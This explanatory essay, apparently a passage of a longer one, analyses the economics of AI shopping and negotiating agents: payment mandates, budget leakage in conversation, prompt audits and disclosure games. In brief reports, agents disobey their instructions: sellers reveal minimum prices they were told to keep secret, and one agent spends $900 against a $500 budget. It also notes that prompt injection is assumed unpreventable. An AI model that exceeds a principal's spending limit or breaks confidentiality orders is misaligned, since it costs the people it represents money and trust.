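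A buyer might sometimes want the seller to see a limit. A restaurant that would pay 80 loses by proving it, but it could gain by proving that its agent can't pay more than 50. But the mandate is a weak commitment because the owner can sign a new one at any time. The protocol also lets a seller that is unsure whether an order meets the buyer's conditions call the owner back to approve it in person. This guards against mistakes, but it could also let the seller bypass the delegate.

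The agent's conduct within its limits remains unproven. An agent allowed to spend up to 80 might pay 50 or 80. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI buyers, notes that mandates do not show that a signed order matched what the person asked for. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and try to limit the damage.

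Mandates also work only with sellers that have adopted them, and there is little sign yet of wide use. Google has added payments made in the owner's absence to AP2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). AP2's documentation still places fully delegated purchases in "the near future".

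### What the conversation gives away

A buyer's agent may reveal in conversation what its mandate does not disclose. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for headphones in 720 short conversations. In half of them, it had a secret budget of between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had only a description of the customer (for example, a consultant who takes long flights), written to suggest one of the same amounts. Another model then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

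A budget $100 higher raised the guess by only $21 on average when the agent had a secret budget, but by the full $100 when it had a description. Removing every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcripts made little difference, so the clues were in how the agent shopped.

The customers were imaginary, and the correct answer was the amount the researchers had in mind when they wrote each description. The experiment shows that the models' guesses match the researchers' idea of what a consultant would spend, but not that the models could infer a real consultant's limit. Still, a principal who wants to stay hard to read would do better to give her software a numerical limit than a description of her life, and she should hesitate to publish such a description to prove her instructions.

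### A known prompt is not known behaviour

The easiest way to disclose instructions is to publish them. Some AI companies do so for their own chatbots, but a firm that published its negotiator's prompt would reveal its strategy to the other side. For much the same reason, Jin and colleagues think it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to the public. A published prompt may also differ from the one in use, unless the sealed machine's fingerprint covers it.

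Even if the farmer does all of this, and the restaurants are certain that her model has been told to refuse anything under 50, they don't know that it will. The sellers that revealed their minimum price in Shah and colleagues' experiment had been told not to, and the agent that spent $900 on an iPhone had a budget of $500. A proven prompt shows the restaurants what the farmer wanted, which may be useful evidence about her, but only trials show what the model does with it.

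She could give her model, prompt and fallback in confidence to an outside auditor, who would run those trials and show the restaurants only the results. If the software refused every low offer in 200 trials, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it accepts such offers less than 1.5 per cent of the time, at least from negotiators like those in the trials. A buyer trained to pressure that particular model might get low offers accepted much more often, and the result would no longer apply if she changed the model or the prompt.

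The restaurants also need to know that the software they face is the software that was audited. Jin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which sealed hardware proves that a model has passed an audit. Xia and colleagues describe a cryptographic version, in which a company proves how well its model does on an auditor's questions without revealing the model. In one test on a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took about two minutes and covered only part of the calculation. Neither method has a track record with negotiating software.

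Proven instructions and obedient software also don't guarantee a deal. In Xie's model, both sides' software may have to ensure that the buyer keeps 20 per cent of the goods' value. If the seller's software estimates that value at 100, it sets a price of 80. If the buyer's software estimates it at 90, it will pay at most 72. The talks fail even though both principals chose the same rule and could prove it.

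### Why silence can give a farmer away

So far the farmer has been willing to prove things. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that she may have little choice. If proof would take her no money or effort, and the other side knows she could provide it, her silence becomes evidence against her.

Their argument is easiest to see with product quality. Suppose four farms sell crates worth $10, $20, $30 and $40, and buyers can't tell them apart. If no farm proves its quality, buyers pay the average, $25. The farm with the $40 crates does better by showing a test result. The other farms' crates are then worth $20 on average, so the $30 farm shows its result too. That leaves an average of $15, so the $20 farm does the same. Buyers can then work out that the last farm sells the $10 crates, even though it has shown them nothing, because the other three have proved their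 quality.

In the base game this takes one step. Resolved farms prove their fallback to get 50 instead of 45, so only unresolved farms stay silent. Li's strong issuers received the terms offered to weak ones, but would have avoided this in the same way if they could have shown their endowments.

The argument can fail in several ways. One is that proof may cost too much. A resolved farm gains only 5 from proof, so it won't pay more than that. If 40 per cent of farms are resolved, a resolved farm won't pay even a dollar, because the restaurants already offer 50 to everybody. But when 30 per cent are resolved, the restaurants gain 15 on average from knowing which farms are resolved. If each proof cost 8, the restaurants could pay for the 30 per cent of farms that used it, at an average cost of 2.4, and still gain 12.6 on average. Xie similarly finds that sellers provide too little verification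 when they ignore what it saves the buyer.

The restaurants may also doubt that a farm has the means to prove its fallback. Suppose 60 per cent of farms are resolved, but only half of those have software that can produce a proof. Even if all of that half use it, 43 per cent of the silent farms are resolved, above the 37.5 per cent at which the restaurants stop making the hard demand. So while such software is rare, an unresolved farmer can say that hers doesn't support proofs and still get 50. That excuse stops working once more than 60 per cent of the resolved farms can prove their fallback and do so.

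Finally, the evidence may also expose other information, such as the growing methods in the farm's records. In theory, it would help to use programs that disclose information only to a counterparty bound not to misuse it. A modest practical version is to show only the relevant line of a mandate.

### Who would want the proof?

Each side's gain depends on whether the farmer proves her fallback or her delegate's orders. The table below gives the average results when 30 per cent of farms are resolved. The last row assumes that every farm gives its software a binding order and proves it.

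| What the restaurants can verify | Restaurants get | Resolved farm gets | Unresolved farm gets | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farm's fallback | 71 | 50 | 20 | 0% |
| Nothing, and half the unresolved farms bluff | 60.5 | 50 | 35 | 0% |
| Nothing, and claims are worthless | 56 | 45 | 20 | 30% |
| An order to refuse less than 50, which nobody can overrule | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

An unresolved farmer has good reason to prefer opacity to proof of her fallback, since she averages 35 when half of farms like hers bluff and 20 when the restaurants can check. But she gains only while restaurants still give claims some credence. If every unresolved farm bluffs, she averages 20 again, and the only effect of opacity is that the resolved farms lose their deals.

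A farmer choosing her software before she knows how good her fallback will be might make the same choice. Over both possibilities, she would average 29 if fallbacks were verified and 39.5 if half of unresolved farms bluffed. A company that sells negotiating software to farms therefore has some reason to keep it hard to read, even if most of its customers are honest.

She would do even better if she could prove the orders she gave her software while hiding her fallback. A sealed price check would let her do this if she could also show that she won't step in. The restaurants would then get 50, less than they get when claims are worthless. They therefore have reason to welcome tools that prove what a farm could earn elsewhere and to resist tools that prove what its software will refuse, though a single system might prove both.

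Xie predicts that principals who can't check the other side's software will give more rigid orders to their own, and that better verification would let both sides allow more discretion. Nobody has tested this prediction. If it is right, a farmer who distrusts the restaurants' software might order her own to refuse 20, and its refusal would then be weaker evidence that she has another buyer.
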